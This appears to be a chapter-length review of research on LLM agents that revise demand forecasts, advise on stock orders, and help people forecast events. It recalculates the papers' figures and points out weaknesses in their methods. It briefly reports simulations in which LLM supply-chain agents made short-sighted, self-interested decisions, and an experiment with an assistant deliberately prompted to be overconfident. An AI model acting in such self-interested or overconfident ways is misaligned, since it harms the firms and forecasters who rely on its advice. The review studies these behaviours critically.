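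A second diagram links each factor to data. If no data exist for a factor, the agents use a documented, measurable proxy. The system uses this diagram to choose the model's inputs and design. A user can compare successive forecasts and trace a change from the document that prompted it, through the choice of data, to the revised model.

Trip.com's trace shows why the forecast for 1 January fell from 1,012.5 to 607.5, while TraceMAS can show why the model now includes drilling activity, a change that may affect every forecast it makes. A causal map is harder to check against a single outcome, because a forecast can be accurate even if one of the map's arrows is wrong.

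### The 2026 Spring Festival

Liao and colleagues tested their system in three case studies, all on the same air route. In one, they forecast 23 days from 1 February 2026, including the Spring Festival holiday from 15 to 23 February, when demand on the route drops sharply. They compared the revised forecast with the TimesFM baseline and with Prophet, a statistical model given information about holidays.

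| Forecast | MAE, all 23 days | MAPE, all 23 days | MAE, holiday | MAPE, holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM baseline | 530.25 | 131.06% | 857.28 | 262.76% |
| Prophet | 342.45 | 82.66% | 507.28 | 155.95% |
| After revision | 119.17 | 22.33% | 101.59 | 32.84% |

TimesFM continued the level of demand from before the holiday. Prophet lowered its forecast, but not by enough. The agent looked up the matching days in the 2025 lunar calendar and used demand on those days as its forecast. Low holiday demand inflates all the percentage errors, but the revision also reduced the holiday MAE by 88% compared with the baseline and 80% compared with Prophet.

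A short program could also look up last year's holiday and copy the values. Liao and colleagues didn't compare the agent with one, so their results don't show that this job needs a language model. If the program did as well, the agent's benefit would be that it writes the explanation and handles many kinds of events without a separate program for each. The results also come from a single route, so they are weak evidence about others.

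### Four holidays in one forecast

The next case study covered the 126 days from 31 December 2025 to 5 May 2026, which included four holidays. Separate helper agents studied the holidays and proposed edits, which the system applied under the same rules. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE).

| Period | TimesFM baseline | Prophet | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year (3 days) | 304.36 | 240.65 | 28.42 |
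| Spring Festival (9 days) | 742.70 | 508.63 | 89.28 |
| Qingming (3 days) | 324.18 | 199.37 | 169.32 |
| Labour Day (5 days) | 516.39 | 188.31 | 58.96 |
| All 126 days | 259.81 | 182.92 | 185.72 |

The revised forecast was the best of the three for every holiday, yet over the whole period its MAE was slightly worse than Prophet's. The other 106 days explain this. Subtracting the holiday errors from the total gives Prophet an average miss on those days of

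(126 × 182.92 − 6,839) / 106 = 153

The same calculation gives 205 for the revised forecast and 204 for the TimesFM baseline. The agent corrected the forecasts for holidays but barely changed those for ordinary days, on which TimesFM was much worse than Prophet. Combining Prophet's forecasts for ordinary days with the revised ones for holidays would have given an MAE of about 142, lower than any of the three forecasts. This calculation uses hindsight, but it suggests that a company should compare several baselines before it has an agent revise one.

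The revised forecast did have a lower MAPE than Prophet over the whole period, at 18.91% against 27.3%. MAPE gives more weight to days with low demand, such as the holidays that the agent corrected.

The Qingming holiday shows a limit of checking edits one at a time. It lasted from 4 to 6 April, but the trace contains only an edit that multiplied the baseline for 6 April by 0.65. That edit was valid, and none of the described checks looks for days that the agent should have changed but didn't.

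The agent also treated the Spring Festival differently in the two case studies. In the 23-day forecast it used the 2025 values unchanged, and in the longer one it scaled them for the change in normal demand since then. The longer forecast had a smaller holiday error, 89 compared with 102, although it started a month earlier. Plausible evidence supported both edits, so a planner couldn't have known from the trace alone which to prefer.

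### A memory of past errors

In the remaining case study, the agent learns from its record. Once the true values are known, the system compares them with the baseline and the revised forecast and stores a lesson for later runs. For instance, if a revision made the error larger, a language model writes a one-sentence criticism of it.

Liao and colleagues tried this on three consecutive weeks in January 2026, none of which contained a holiday. For the second and third weeks, they ran the agent both with and without access to the memory.

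| Week | MAE without memory | MAE with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5–11 January | 33.85 | – |
| 12–18 January | 172.03 | 176.19 |
| 19–25 January | 92.94 | 60.10 |

The memory made the forecast for the second week slightly worse but cut the error for the third by about 35%. At the start of the second week, it held only one lesson, that true demand in the first week had been 1.025 times the baseline. The ratio rose to 1.181 in the second week, so before the third week the agent could see that the baseline had been too low twice, and by more the second time.

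Both versions were better than no revision, even in the second week. True demand that week averaged 1,327 and the baseline forecast averaged 1,124, so the baseline's MAE was at least 203. Whether memory helps is much less certain, because it improved one result and slightly worsened the other.

The agent may also keep applying a remembered correction after the reason for it has ended. If a temporary surge raises demand by 18% and the agent still adds 18% after the surge ends, a forecast that would have been accurate will be 18% too high. The system would record that failure afterwards and could learn from it, but the company would already have used the forecast.

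### What each check lets through

A test on past data works only if the data include a similar event. Suppose a rail line opens next month and will take passengers from Trip.com's air route for the first time. A rule that lowers the forecast from the opening date changes nothing in the validation period, so the test can't show whether the cut should be 5% or 40%. If the system tries the same cut on ordinary past days, the cut will look harmful and the system will reject it. It could have rejected the 10% cut for Typhoon Saola for the same reason, even though that cut halved the error on the day.

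CastClaw can hand such a question to an expert. This is probably the right response, but Tao and colleagues don't say what evidence should then be enough to change the forecast.

Rules about permitted edits work for a first-time event. The agent can lower the forecast for the days after the opening, and the trace will record the change. But the same rules would accept a badly wrong number. If the agent had multiplied the New Year forecast by 1.60 instead of 0.60, the result would have been 1,620 instead of 607.5. The dates would still have been valid, and the entry could have cited the same evidence. A test on the previous New Year would have caught the mistake.

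Trip.com instructs its agent to rank a user's word below lessons from memory and comparisons with the same period in earlier years. A helper agent that has only a user's instruction should give its proposal a confidence of 0.3, compared with 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree. This offers some protection against the optimism that led company planners to raise forecasts too far, but it adds another difficulty for first-time events such as the new rail line, where the user may be the only source.

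A person could approve the revisions that have no precedent. Liao and colleagues list user approval of revisions with a large effect as future work. The supervisors in the experiments by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) were too optimistic, so approval alone may let too many revisions through. The trace could give the approver evidence, such as how often the agent's earlier cuts for new competitors were too large. Until the company has a few such cases, it could approve a modest cut and update it after the first days of sales.

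## People reviewing an agent's demand forecasts and stock orders

Nobody reviewed the agent's edits in Trip.com's tests, but people worked directly with an LLM agent's proposals in two other projects from 2026. Forecasters at Amazon use an agent called Finny to adjust their demand forecasts and can discuss its changes with a second agent. In a classroom experiment, players managed a shop's stock with advice from an agent, and the researchers compared the players' profits with what the agent earned alone.

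### How Finny adjusts a forecast

*Finny* (Ravindra, Bajaj and Mehta, 2026) describes a system that starts from a statistical forecast and adjusts it using a team's written procedures. Analysts could do this by hand, but they would have to apply the same rules to dozens of related series, such as one product category in several regions.

One agent prepares all the adjustments. For each series it calculates growth over the past quarter and year, along with measures of trend and volatility. It then searches the procedures for relevant rules and proposes a percentage change for each period, with a reason. The new forecast is

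new forecast = old forecast × (1 + α)

The agent adjusts a forecast by multiplying it by 1 + α, where α lies between −1 and 1, so it can cut the forecast to zero or at most double it. In an example from the paper, sales have grown by 15% in a year, but the procedures call for caution with seasonal products, so the agent sets α to 0.12, which raises a forecast of 1,000 to 1,120.

A reviewer should ask whether the statistical model has already projected that growth, because the adjustment would then count it twice. The formula also can't raise a forecast of zero, which could matter for a product that is about to launch.

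A forecaster who disagrees with a proposal can tell the second agent what to change. To limit how much text it processes, this agent works only with the material on one series and the last 4,000 tokens of the conversation. In a long discussion, an early instruction could fall outside that limit.

### What the judges agreed with

Five expert judges made 124 assessments of the first agent's proposals, covering 109 series (124 according to the *Finny* poster). They agreed completely with the proposal in 39 assessments, partially in 82 and not at all in 3. They rated quality 3.93 out of 5 on average.

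Ravindra and colleagues combine complete and partial agreement to report 97.6% alignment with experts. The same data show that the judges had some objection in 69% of cases. The paper also gives an agreement score of 0.645, which matches a count of each partial agreement as half:

(39 + 0.5 × 82) / 124 = 0.645

The paper doesn't define partial agreement, which could mean that a judge would change one week slightly or reject half the adjustments. Judges who did not fully agree needed only two prompts on average to get an acceptable revision from the second agent. Reviewing a proposal may therefore take little time, although a forecast that judges accept isn't necessarily accurate.

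The results would be easier to interpret if several judges had assessed every series. There were 124 assessments of 109 series, so at least 94 series had only one. Finny's result is about as good as a colleague's if two Amazon experts also agree completely in only a third of cases, but much worse if experts nearly always agree with each other.

The judges may also have anchored on the agent's numbers, as people seem to have done in the test-score experiments. Asking the judges for their own adjustments first would have avoided this.

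### Why a small deviation can hide opposite decisions

The second comparison used adjustments that experts had made earlier, so anchoring can't explain its results. It covered 16 series over 80 weeks, or 1,280 forecasts. Finny's forecasts differed from the experts' by 5.89% on average, and the correlation between them was 0.993.

The experts and the agent start from the same statistical forecast, so both figures are less impressive than they look. If neither changes the forecast much, their final numbers will be close even when they disagree about every change. The forecasts in this example are made up.

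| Series | Statistical forecast | Expert's forecast | Agent's forecast | Difference from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,050 | 990 | 5.7% |
| B | 5,000 | 4,750 | 5,050 | 6.3% |
| C | 20,000 | 21,000 | 19,800 | 5.7% |

The agent moved every forecast in the opposite direction from the expert, yet the average difference is 5.9% and the correlation is above 0.999. The correlation is high because series C is much larger than series A in both columns.

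Finny may still have chosen the right directions, but the comparison would be more useful if it also showed how far the unadjusted forecasts were from the experts'. If they differed by 15%, Finny reproduced most of the experts' changes, but if they differed by 6%, leaving the forecasts alone would have come about as close to the experts' forecasts.

### When the expert and the agent share an error

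Even perfect agreement with experts wouldn't show that an agent's forecasts are accurate. Suppose a team's procedures say to raise forecasts by about 20% before a sales event. The statistical model forecasts 1,000 units for the week of the event, and customers buy 1,020. If the agent and the experts both followed the procedures, they would agree on a forecast of about 1,200 units, which is about 180 too high.

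| Forecaster | Forecast | Difference from expert | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1,200 | – | 180 |
| Agent that follows the procedures | 1,190 | 0.8% | 170 |
| Statistical model | 1,000 | 16.7% | 20 |

A judge would probably record complete agreement with the agent, even though the agent made the forecast much worse. An agent that had left the forecast at 1,000 would have been nearly right but scored badly for agreement.

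A shared error like this is plausible because the agent reads rules that reflect the experts' beliefs. If staff are too optimistic about promotions, as planners in the company studies often were, the written procedures may be too. A language model may also have similar weaknesses without any written rule. In simulations by Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), LLM agents at several stages of a supply chain made short-sighted and self-interested decisions that made the whole chain less efficient, much as people's decisions can.

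Agreement with experts is still a reasonable target if a team knows that its experts improve forecasts and wants the same quality in less time. Amazon could test whether they do by scoring the statistical forecasts, the experts' versions and Finny's against actual demand. The experts' adjustments are historical, so demand for most of those 80 weeks is probably known by now. Ravindra and colleagues report no such comparison.

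### Time saved

The clearest benefit that Ravindra and colleagues claim is a 70% reduction in the time spent on manual analysis, which saves 2,400 hours a year, or more than one full-time job, in the teams that tried the system. If both figures refer to the same work, the analysis used to take about 3,430 hours a year and now takes about 1,030.

The paper doesn't specify how the team measured this, or whether the remaining hours include checking the agent's reasons and talking to the second agent. That matters because forecasters can save time by checking less, and one who accepts every proposal unread saves almost all the time that checking takes.

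Microsoft has reported large savings from a different use of LLMs, tracking monthly changes in the demand for servers. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), by Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, describes how planners used to spend several days on this, often with help from engineers and data scientists. An LLM now writes a report that lists the changes, who made them and why, and points out possible errors, so planners can complete the analysis without the specialists.

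A related tool answers planners' questions, such as how much it would cost to install some servers a week earlier. It was about 90% accurate with GPT-4, an older model. At that rate, planners need to spend some of the time they save checking answers, and one unnoticed error could cost more than many hours of their work.

Time saved is a useful outcome only if the quality of the result is measured too. Researchers could give some forecasters the agent and others the usual tools, then compare the two groups' hours and errors.

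### The stock game

The classroom experiment measured results directly, because each player's orders led to a profit or a loss. Each player manages the stock of one product over many rounds. In each round, they see how much is on the shelf, what they have already ordered and how much customers wanted in the past, then place a new order. Deliveries arrive, customers buy, and the shop loses any sale it can't fill. Leftover stock carries over to the next round at a cost.

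A formula from operations research, the mathematical study of business decisions, suggests an order. It first sets a target for the total stock on the shelf and on its way:

target = (1 + L) × average demand + z × √(1 + L) × standard deviation

L is the number of rounds that a delivery is supposed to take, and the standard deviation measures how much demand varies. The number z sets the safety margin and rises with the profit on a sale compared with the cost of a leftover unit. The suggested order is the target minus the stock that the shop already has or expects. It can't be negative or exceed a cap of

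average demand + 1.645 × standard deviation

### One ordering round

Suppose the shop earns €4 on each unit sold and pays €1 for each unit left at the end of a round. It should then aim to meet all demand in 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of cases, which makes z about 0.84. Demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and deliveries should take one round. The target is

2 × 100 + 0.84 × √2 × 20 = 224

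The shop has 60 units on the shelf and 90 on order, so the formula suggests ordering 224 − 150 = 74.

But the 90 units were due in the previous round. If the shipment is lost, only the 60 units on the shelf should count. The gap to the target is then 164, and the cap reduces the order to 133. Someone has to decide whether to wait for the missing shipment or order more.

Assume customers want 100 units in this round and the next. The shop sells the 60 it has, and the new order arrives in time for the next round. The table shows that round's profit.

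| What happens to the 90 units | Order 74 | Order 133 |
|---|---|---|
| They never arrive | €296 | €367 |
| They arrive together with the new order | €336 | €277 |

The larger order earns €71 more if the shipment is lost and €59 less if it is only late. Counting only this round, it pays to override the formula if the probability of a lost shipment is above 59 / (71 + 59) = 45%. The formula doesn't account for this probability because it assumes that every order will arrive.

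### What the agent adds to the formula

The LLM agent receives the formula's suggestion and the figures behind it, along with the product description and the date. It keeps short notes for later rounds, then chooses an order and explains the choice.

In one simulated case, the formula's suggested order for a strap top was zero because it counted 936 units as on the way. The agent worked out that several shipments were lost and that only 390 units could still arrive, so it ordered 210.

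The same tendency to look for an explanation can produce errors. In another case, demand varied randomly around 100. After one round with demand of 145, the agent concluded that demand had risen permanently and forecast about 145 for the next round. Demand in the next five rounds was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

Before involving people, the researchers tested the agent on 1,320 stock problems, some artificial and some based on sales at the fashion chain H&M. The score is the shop's profit as a share of what it would earn if it met all demand and had no stock left over. Losses count as zero. The table gives some results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The rows for demand and fashion sales include only problems with reliable deliveries.

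| Type of problem | Formula alone | Agent alone | Agent revises the formula's order | Formula uses the agent's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable demand | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Sudden rise in demand | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Real fashion sales | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| Late and lost deliveries | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.218 |

When deliveries were reliable, it was usually better for the agent to estimate demand and the formula to calculate the order. When orders could disappear, the agent needed to make the final decision on the order. When demand was stable, the formula alone did best. The choice of language model also matters, since GPT-5 Mini improved very little when it was given the formula's suggestion.

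A reviewer could also look for another weakness: the agent tended to overstock, and it responded less than the formula did to the costs that should determine how much to order. When a lost sale cost the same as a leftover unit, an agent that revised the formula's orders ended 67% of rounds with stock left over, compared with 47% for the formula alone. When a lost sale cost 19 times as much, the figures rose to 74% and 60%.

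### Three ways to involve the players

The researchers ran the game with 69 volunteers in a class. Participation was anonymous and did not affect grades. Each player was meant to complete three games, about swimwear, a blazer and trousers, with a different arrangement in each:

- **Formula only.** The player saw the formula's suggestion and chose the order.
- **Review of every order.** The player also saw the agent's suggested order and its reasons. They could give feedback, to which the agent responded with a revised order, but the player made the final choice.
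- **Occasional guidance.** The agent placed the orders itself. Every four rounds the game paused and the player could type advice, which the agent had instructions to follow.

The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements to the games and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some players ran out of time, so they completed only 187 of a possible 207 games. The researchers also ran the agent alone 100 times on each game, because its orders varied from run to run.

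Players who reviewed every order scored 0.534 on average. After adjusting for differences between players and games, the researchers estimate that these players scored 0.068 higher than those with the formula-only version and 0.072 higher than those with occasional guidance. Both differences were statistically significant.

Players who reviewed every order also scored significantly higher than the agent alone. For each game, the researchers took the higher of the agent's score and the average score of players who had only the formula. These higher scores averaged 0.484 over the three games, so the agent's own average was at most that. People also added value without an LLM, since players who had only the formula beat the formula used without a player.

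This is a stronger result than in the test-score experiments, where changing a good model's forecasts didn't improve them. The players had no private information either, but the formula and the agent made errors that a careful person could find. In the trousers game, the clearest example, a quarter of orders on average never arrived, but the agent sometimes counted them, as the formula did. In later rounds, players ordered more than the agent suggested.

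In the blazer game, players ordered less than the agent in summer and more as autumn approached. They also often departed from its suggestions just after demand jumped. The researchers conclude that people and agents add value through the same kind of reasoning but miss different things. However, the reported departures are averages, which don't show how much each kind of change contributed to profit. Some of the players' reactions to a jump in demand may have been as mistaken as the agent's reaction to the 145.

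All the evidence comes from three games, each with one fixed demand series. More players would make the averages for these games more precise, but wouldn't show what happens with other products. The games had trends, seasons or lost orders, and none had plain stable demand, where the benchmark suggests that both agent and player might do best to leave the formula alone.

### How many players added something

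Players using an agent can average a higher score than both the agent alone and the same players unaided, even if no individual beats both the agent and their own unaided score. Suppose the agent scores 0.5 alone. One player scores 0.3 unaided and 0.5 by copying the agent's orders. Another ignores the agent and scores 0.6 either way. Their average rises from 0.45 to 0.55, which is above the agent's 0.5, but neither player scored higher than the better of the agent's score and their own unaided score.

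The researchers therefore define a player's contribution as

contribution = score with the agent − the higher of (score without the agent, agent's score alone)

In this experiment, "without the agent" means using only the formula. The average contribution was 0.019, which is promising but not statistically significant at the usual level (one-sided p = 0.064).

The share of players with a positive contribution is harder to find, since nobody played the same game both with and without the agent. The researchers instead compare the scores of players who reviewed the agent's orders with a second set of scores. To build the second set, they take the score of each player who had only the formula and replace it with the agent's score if the agent's was higher.

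Suppose 60% of the scores in the second group are at or below 0.5, compared with 40% in the first. If reviewing the agent's orders had helped nobody beat the better alternative, at least 60% of the reviewers' scores would also be at or below 0.5. Only 40% are, so at least 20% of players must have gained. The widest gap the researchers found at any threshold was 20.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.7 to 32.9), and they conclude that at least a fifth of people benefit in this sense from working with the agent.

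That minimum may be too high, because searching for the widest gap picks up random differences as well as real ones. Two random samples of about 62 scores from the same population would, by a rough calculation, have a widest gap of about 11 points on average. The method also gives no upper limit on how many players did worse than the better alternative. If a fifth gain and another fifth lose, a company would want to know which people to assign to the review.

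### Frequent review or occasional guidance

Results were better when players reviewed every order than when they gave advice every four rounds, but the experiment doesn't show that frequency caused the difference, because the two arrangements also gave players different powers. A reviewer could change an order from 74 to 133, while an adviser could only write something like "make more generous orders" and leave the agent to choose the number, which might be 80 or 180.

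To separate these effects, researchers could let some players type advice in every round and others set the exact order only every fourth round. They could also test advice that changes a setting, such as telling the system to stop counting shipments more than one round late. In the example, that change would correct the current order and prevent the same error later.

The researchers note that better models or clearer ways to give guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it. Their significance tests don't compare giving the agent occasional guidance with leaving it alone, so they don't establish whether the advice helped.

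Finny combines features of both arrangements. Forecasters give guidance in words, but for a particular series, and can keep giving it until they accept the result. Ravindra and colleagues didn't vary how often people reviewed the forecasts, so we can't tell from their results whether a forecaster should check every series or only some.

The best frequency also depends on the cost of a person's time. Reviewing every order requires four times as many decisions as advising every fourth round. For a product that earns thousands of euros a week, a gain of 0.07 in the score may easily justify the extra decisions, but a shop with 20,000 products can't review them all. It might reserve frequent review for rounds in which a delivery is overdue, or for valuable products, since merchants' overrides at the spare-parts chain raised profit mainly on those.

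### Trust in the agents

Neither project measured trust. Ravindra and colleagues say that Finny's explanations make trust possible, but the judges rated the quality of the adjustments, not their own confidence in the system. A forecaster could rate an adjustment 4 out of 5 and still not trust the system enough to stop checking every number.

The stock game does contain evidence about reliance, because the researchers recorded both the agent's suggestions and the players' orders. They could use these records to test whether players changed bad suggestions more than good ones. The trousers game gives some reason to think so, since players increased the agent's orders when lost shipments had made those orders too small. The test would also need to include rounds in which the agent was right, to show how often players made a good order worse.

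## Language model assistants for people who forecast events

In the stock game, players saw the result of an order a round or two later. People who forecast elections, wars or price moves may wait months for an outcome, and each event happens only once. They usually answer with a probability. A model can advise them, but they enter the final number themselves.

### Machine forecasts before LLM assistants

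Researchers tried this arrangement in 2019 with a website called SAGE. It was an entry in a competition run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, to test whether statistical models could improve the forecasts of large groups of people. From April to November, 547 paid online participants used SAGE to answer 398 forecasting questions about politics, disease, economics and other subjects.

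The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the site. The first showed charts of past data. The second added a forecast from a standard statistical model, which extrapolates a series from its past values. The third also let users change the model's settings. Only 177 of the questions had suitable data, so the versions differed little on the rest.

People who saw the model's forecasts did slightly better on average than people who saw only charts. But they did no better than a control group of 538 people who used a different platform with neither charts nor models. Only the more skilled forecasters clearly gained from the model. SAGE's developers included an adjustable version of the model because of research on algorithm aversion. Users rarely used the controls, and having them did not reliably improve accuracy.

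SAGE also combined everyone's forecasts into one. Its best combined forecast had a Brier score about 10% lower than the control group's best. About a third of that gain came from a better way of averaging people's forecasts, and most of the rest came from adding the forecasts of SAGE's users to the control group's. Adding the machine forecasts to the average contributed only the last 3%, although some of SAGE's users had already seen them.

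### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

SAGE's users could see a model's forecast but couldn't ask questions about it. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that people could talk to. A 2024 version of the paper gives the full design and results.

The researchers recruited 1,152 people online on 21 November 2023. Of these, 991 passed an attention check and used their assistant at least once. Participants received $5, and three people drawn from the most accurate tenth won $100 each. Participants answered six questions about the end of December, all of which required them to forecast a quantity, such as the number of commercial flights in the air worldwide, rather than the probability of an event.

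Each participant had one of three chatbots, which looked the same:

- The well-prompted assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models. Its instructions told it to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It looked for similar past cases, adjusted for current facts and gave a range.
- The overconfident assistant ran on the same model, with instructions to ignore how often similar things had happened and to be too sure of itself.
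- The control group's assistant ran on an older, much weaker model and had instructions not to give forecasts at all.

People could use the assistant as much or as little as they liked after the first message. None of the assistants had internet access.

The researchers measured each answer's error, limited the influence of extreme answers, and divided each error by the spread of the control group's errors to make the six questions comparable. The table also shows each assistant's error when the researchers asked it directly for a forecast.

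| Question | Well-prompted assistant alone | Overconfident assistant alone | Control group's error | Error with well-prompted assistant | Error with overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
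| New AI papers in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Forecasters who used the well-prompted assistant had 24% lower error than the control group, and those who used the overconfident one had 28% lower error. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant.

The Bitcoin question had a large effect on this result. It was about the network's hash rate, a measure of computing power that is in the hundreds of millions in the question's units. Many participants gave far smaller numbers, and some may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The overconfident assistant's users gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the well-prompted assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by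 29%, a significant difference. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated.

### Why the bad assistant helped

Even without the Bitcoin question, it is odd that people gained from an assistant that overestimated the number of migrants almost sixfold. The gain can't be explained by any chatbot making people take the task more seriously, because the control group had a chatbot too. The accuracy of the assistants' own forecasts can't fully explain the gain either, since the overconfident assistant was further from the truth on all six questions.

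Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. That is possible, but the control assistant was both weaker and forbidden to forecast, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better conversation from that of receiving a forecast.

An assistant's estimate can help even if it is wrong, because it shows people roughly how large the answer should be. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people guess 90, 100, 110, 130 and 600. Their average error is 110, almost all of it from the last person. If everyone instead copies the assistant's estimate of 146, the average error falls to 46. But the median error rises from 10 to 46, and four of the five people are less accurate than before.

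The results without the Bitcoin question have this pattern. The right-hand column takes the median for each question and averages the five.

| Assistant | Average error | Average of the medians |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Well-prompted | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The overconfident assistant seems to have prevented wild guesses but made the median answer worse. The well-prompted assistant helped with both, though it improved the median only slightly. An organisation whose forecasters already know the right order of magnitude should therefore not expect gains of 24% or 41%.

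The researchers also divided participants by skill, using their answers to three short warm-up questions. Less skilled people did not benefit significantly more than others, whereas they did in several studies of LLM help with writing and customer support. Three questions are a rough test of skill, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

The experiment doesn't show whether people forecast better than their assistants. The paper reports the assistants' direct forecasts only as percentages of the true values, which is a different scale from the one used for participants' errors. On the flights question, the well-prompted assistant was off by only 4%, so many of its users might have done best to copy its forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that the assistants made people's forecasts worse, but they can't rule it out because the experiment had no group without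 a chatbot.

### Deferring, confirming and reasoning

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small study, tested people alone, models alone and the two together on 30 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

The main study had 78 participants from Berkeley, California, 42 of them students. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own probabilities. Twelve teams had no model, and the other 14 could use one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team forecast 10 questions on business, economics and international relations.

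After the event, Ming sorted the people who had a model into three groups by how they had worked with it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer and added little. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model, asking questions such as what might intervene or what the market could be missing, while the model supplied data. The table multiplies Brier scores by 100, as Ming does, and leaves out one participant with an impossible score.

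| Forecaster | Number | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average | 4 | 5.5 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |

The validators did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 25. The automators did better than people without a model but worse than the weakest model alone, which scored 7.1. Ming summarizes them as matching the model, but the scores don't support this. They may have copied only some answers or asked their questions badly. The cyborgs beat all four models. Ming describes them as matching or beating the market, though on average they were slightly behind it.

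### One question, three scores

An invented example shows how the same model can lead to such different scores. The question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates in December. The person's first guess is 60% and the model's forecast is 20%.

An automator enters the model's 20%. A validator asks the model for reasons why the bank might cut, gets a persuasive list, and raises the forecast to 80%. A cyborg asks what the 20% depends on, finds that the model's answer left out the governor's speech from that morning, and lowers the forecast to 5%.

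| Forecast | Brier score if there is no cut | Brier score if there is a cut | Average if one such cut in ten happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess, 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Automator, 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Validator, 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Cyborg, 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.09 |

The validator asked the model only for evidence in favour of the first guess, although the model also had evidence against it. If the bank does cut rates, the validator gets the best score, and the weakness of this approach shows only over many questions. A record of the final forecasts alone would show that the validator disagreed with the model by 60 points, which looks like independent thinking.

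### How much weight the pilot can bear

Ming calls the study a pilot and its findings preliminary, and is preparing a larger replication. The comparison between the three groups is the least reliable part. The paper doesn't say who sorted people into the groups or whether the sorters already knew the scores. If they knew, they could easily have mistaken a person who reasoned badly with the model for a validator. The analysis also treats each person as independent, although teammates talked to each other, and nine people could come from as few as three teams.

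Another problem is that the questions were live market contracts, and the paper doesn't say whether participants could look up the price. Doing so would make it easy to score 3.8 when the market scores 3.5.

One comparison doesn't depend on how Ming sorted people. The average for everybody who had a model was

(24 × 10.4 + 9 × 31.7 + 9 × 3.8) / 42 = 13.6

People without a model scored 14.7, so access to a model helped very little on average. The teams would have scored far better by submitting the model's forecasts unchanged.

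Ming also measured personal traits. Among people with a model, those who were better at taking another person's perspective made smaller errors. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people without a model but made no detectable difference among those with one. A company probably can't change these traits in its forecasters, but it can change the assistant. A separate group of 30 people used a small model that refused to give answers and asked questions instead. Nine of them (30%) worked like cyborgs, compared with nine of 42 (21%) in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance. The people who would otherwise have copied an answer did about as badly as people without a model, and users rated the assistant 1 or 2 out of 10.

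### When a whole crowd asks the same models

Averaging many people's forecasts can't cancel an error they all share, and people who consult the same model may well share its errors. Consulting different models helps only if those models make different mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this on 568 questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast events and receive scores for accuracy. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If k forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

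k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1 independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2, so asking all three is barely better than asking one. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the most that any number of such models could reach.)

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models share. Spiro defines an error as the probability minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcomes. Someone who always answers 40% and someone who always answers 50% therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they never communicated. The models' correlation with the Metaculus crowd on the same questions would have been a better comparison than figures from other studies.

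Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, it compared the crowd's forecast before November with its forecast the following February or later. The crowd did move towards what the models would have said, but both were also moving towards the truth. Spiro therefore estimated

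shift in crowd = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier crowd) + β₂ × (model − earlier crowd)

Here β₂ measures any pull towards the models' forecasts beyond the pull towards the truth. The estimate was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the crowd's forecast was 40% and the models' forecast was 70%, the estimate would imply a shift of 0.7 percentage points towards the models, with shifts from −0.8 to 2.2 points plausible.

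This is weak evidence that AI errors don't spread. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The test covers ChatGPT's first months, when few forecasters can have relied on it, and looks for the influence of models that came out later. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, about half that of the best of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

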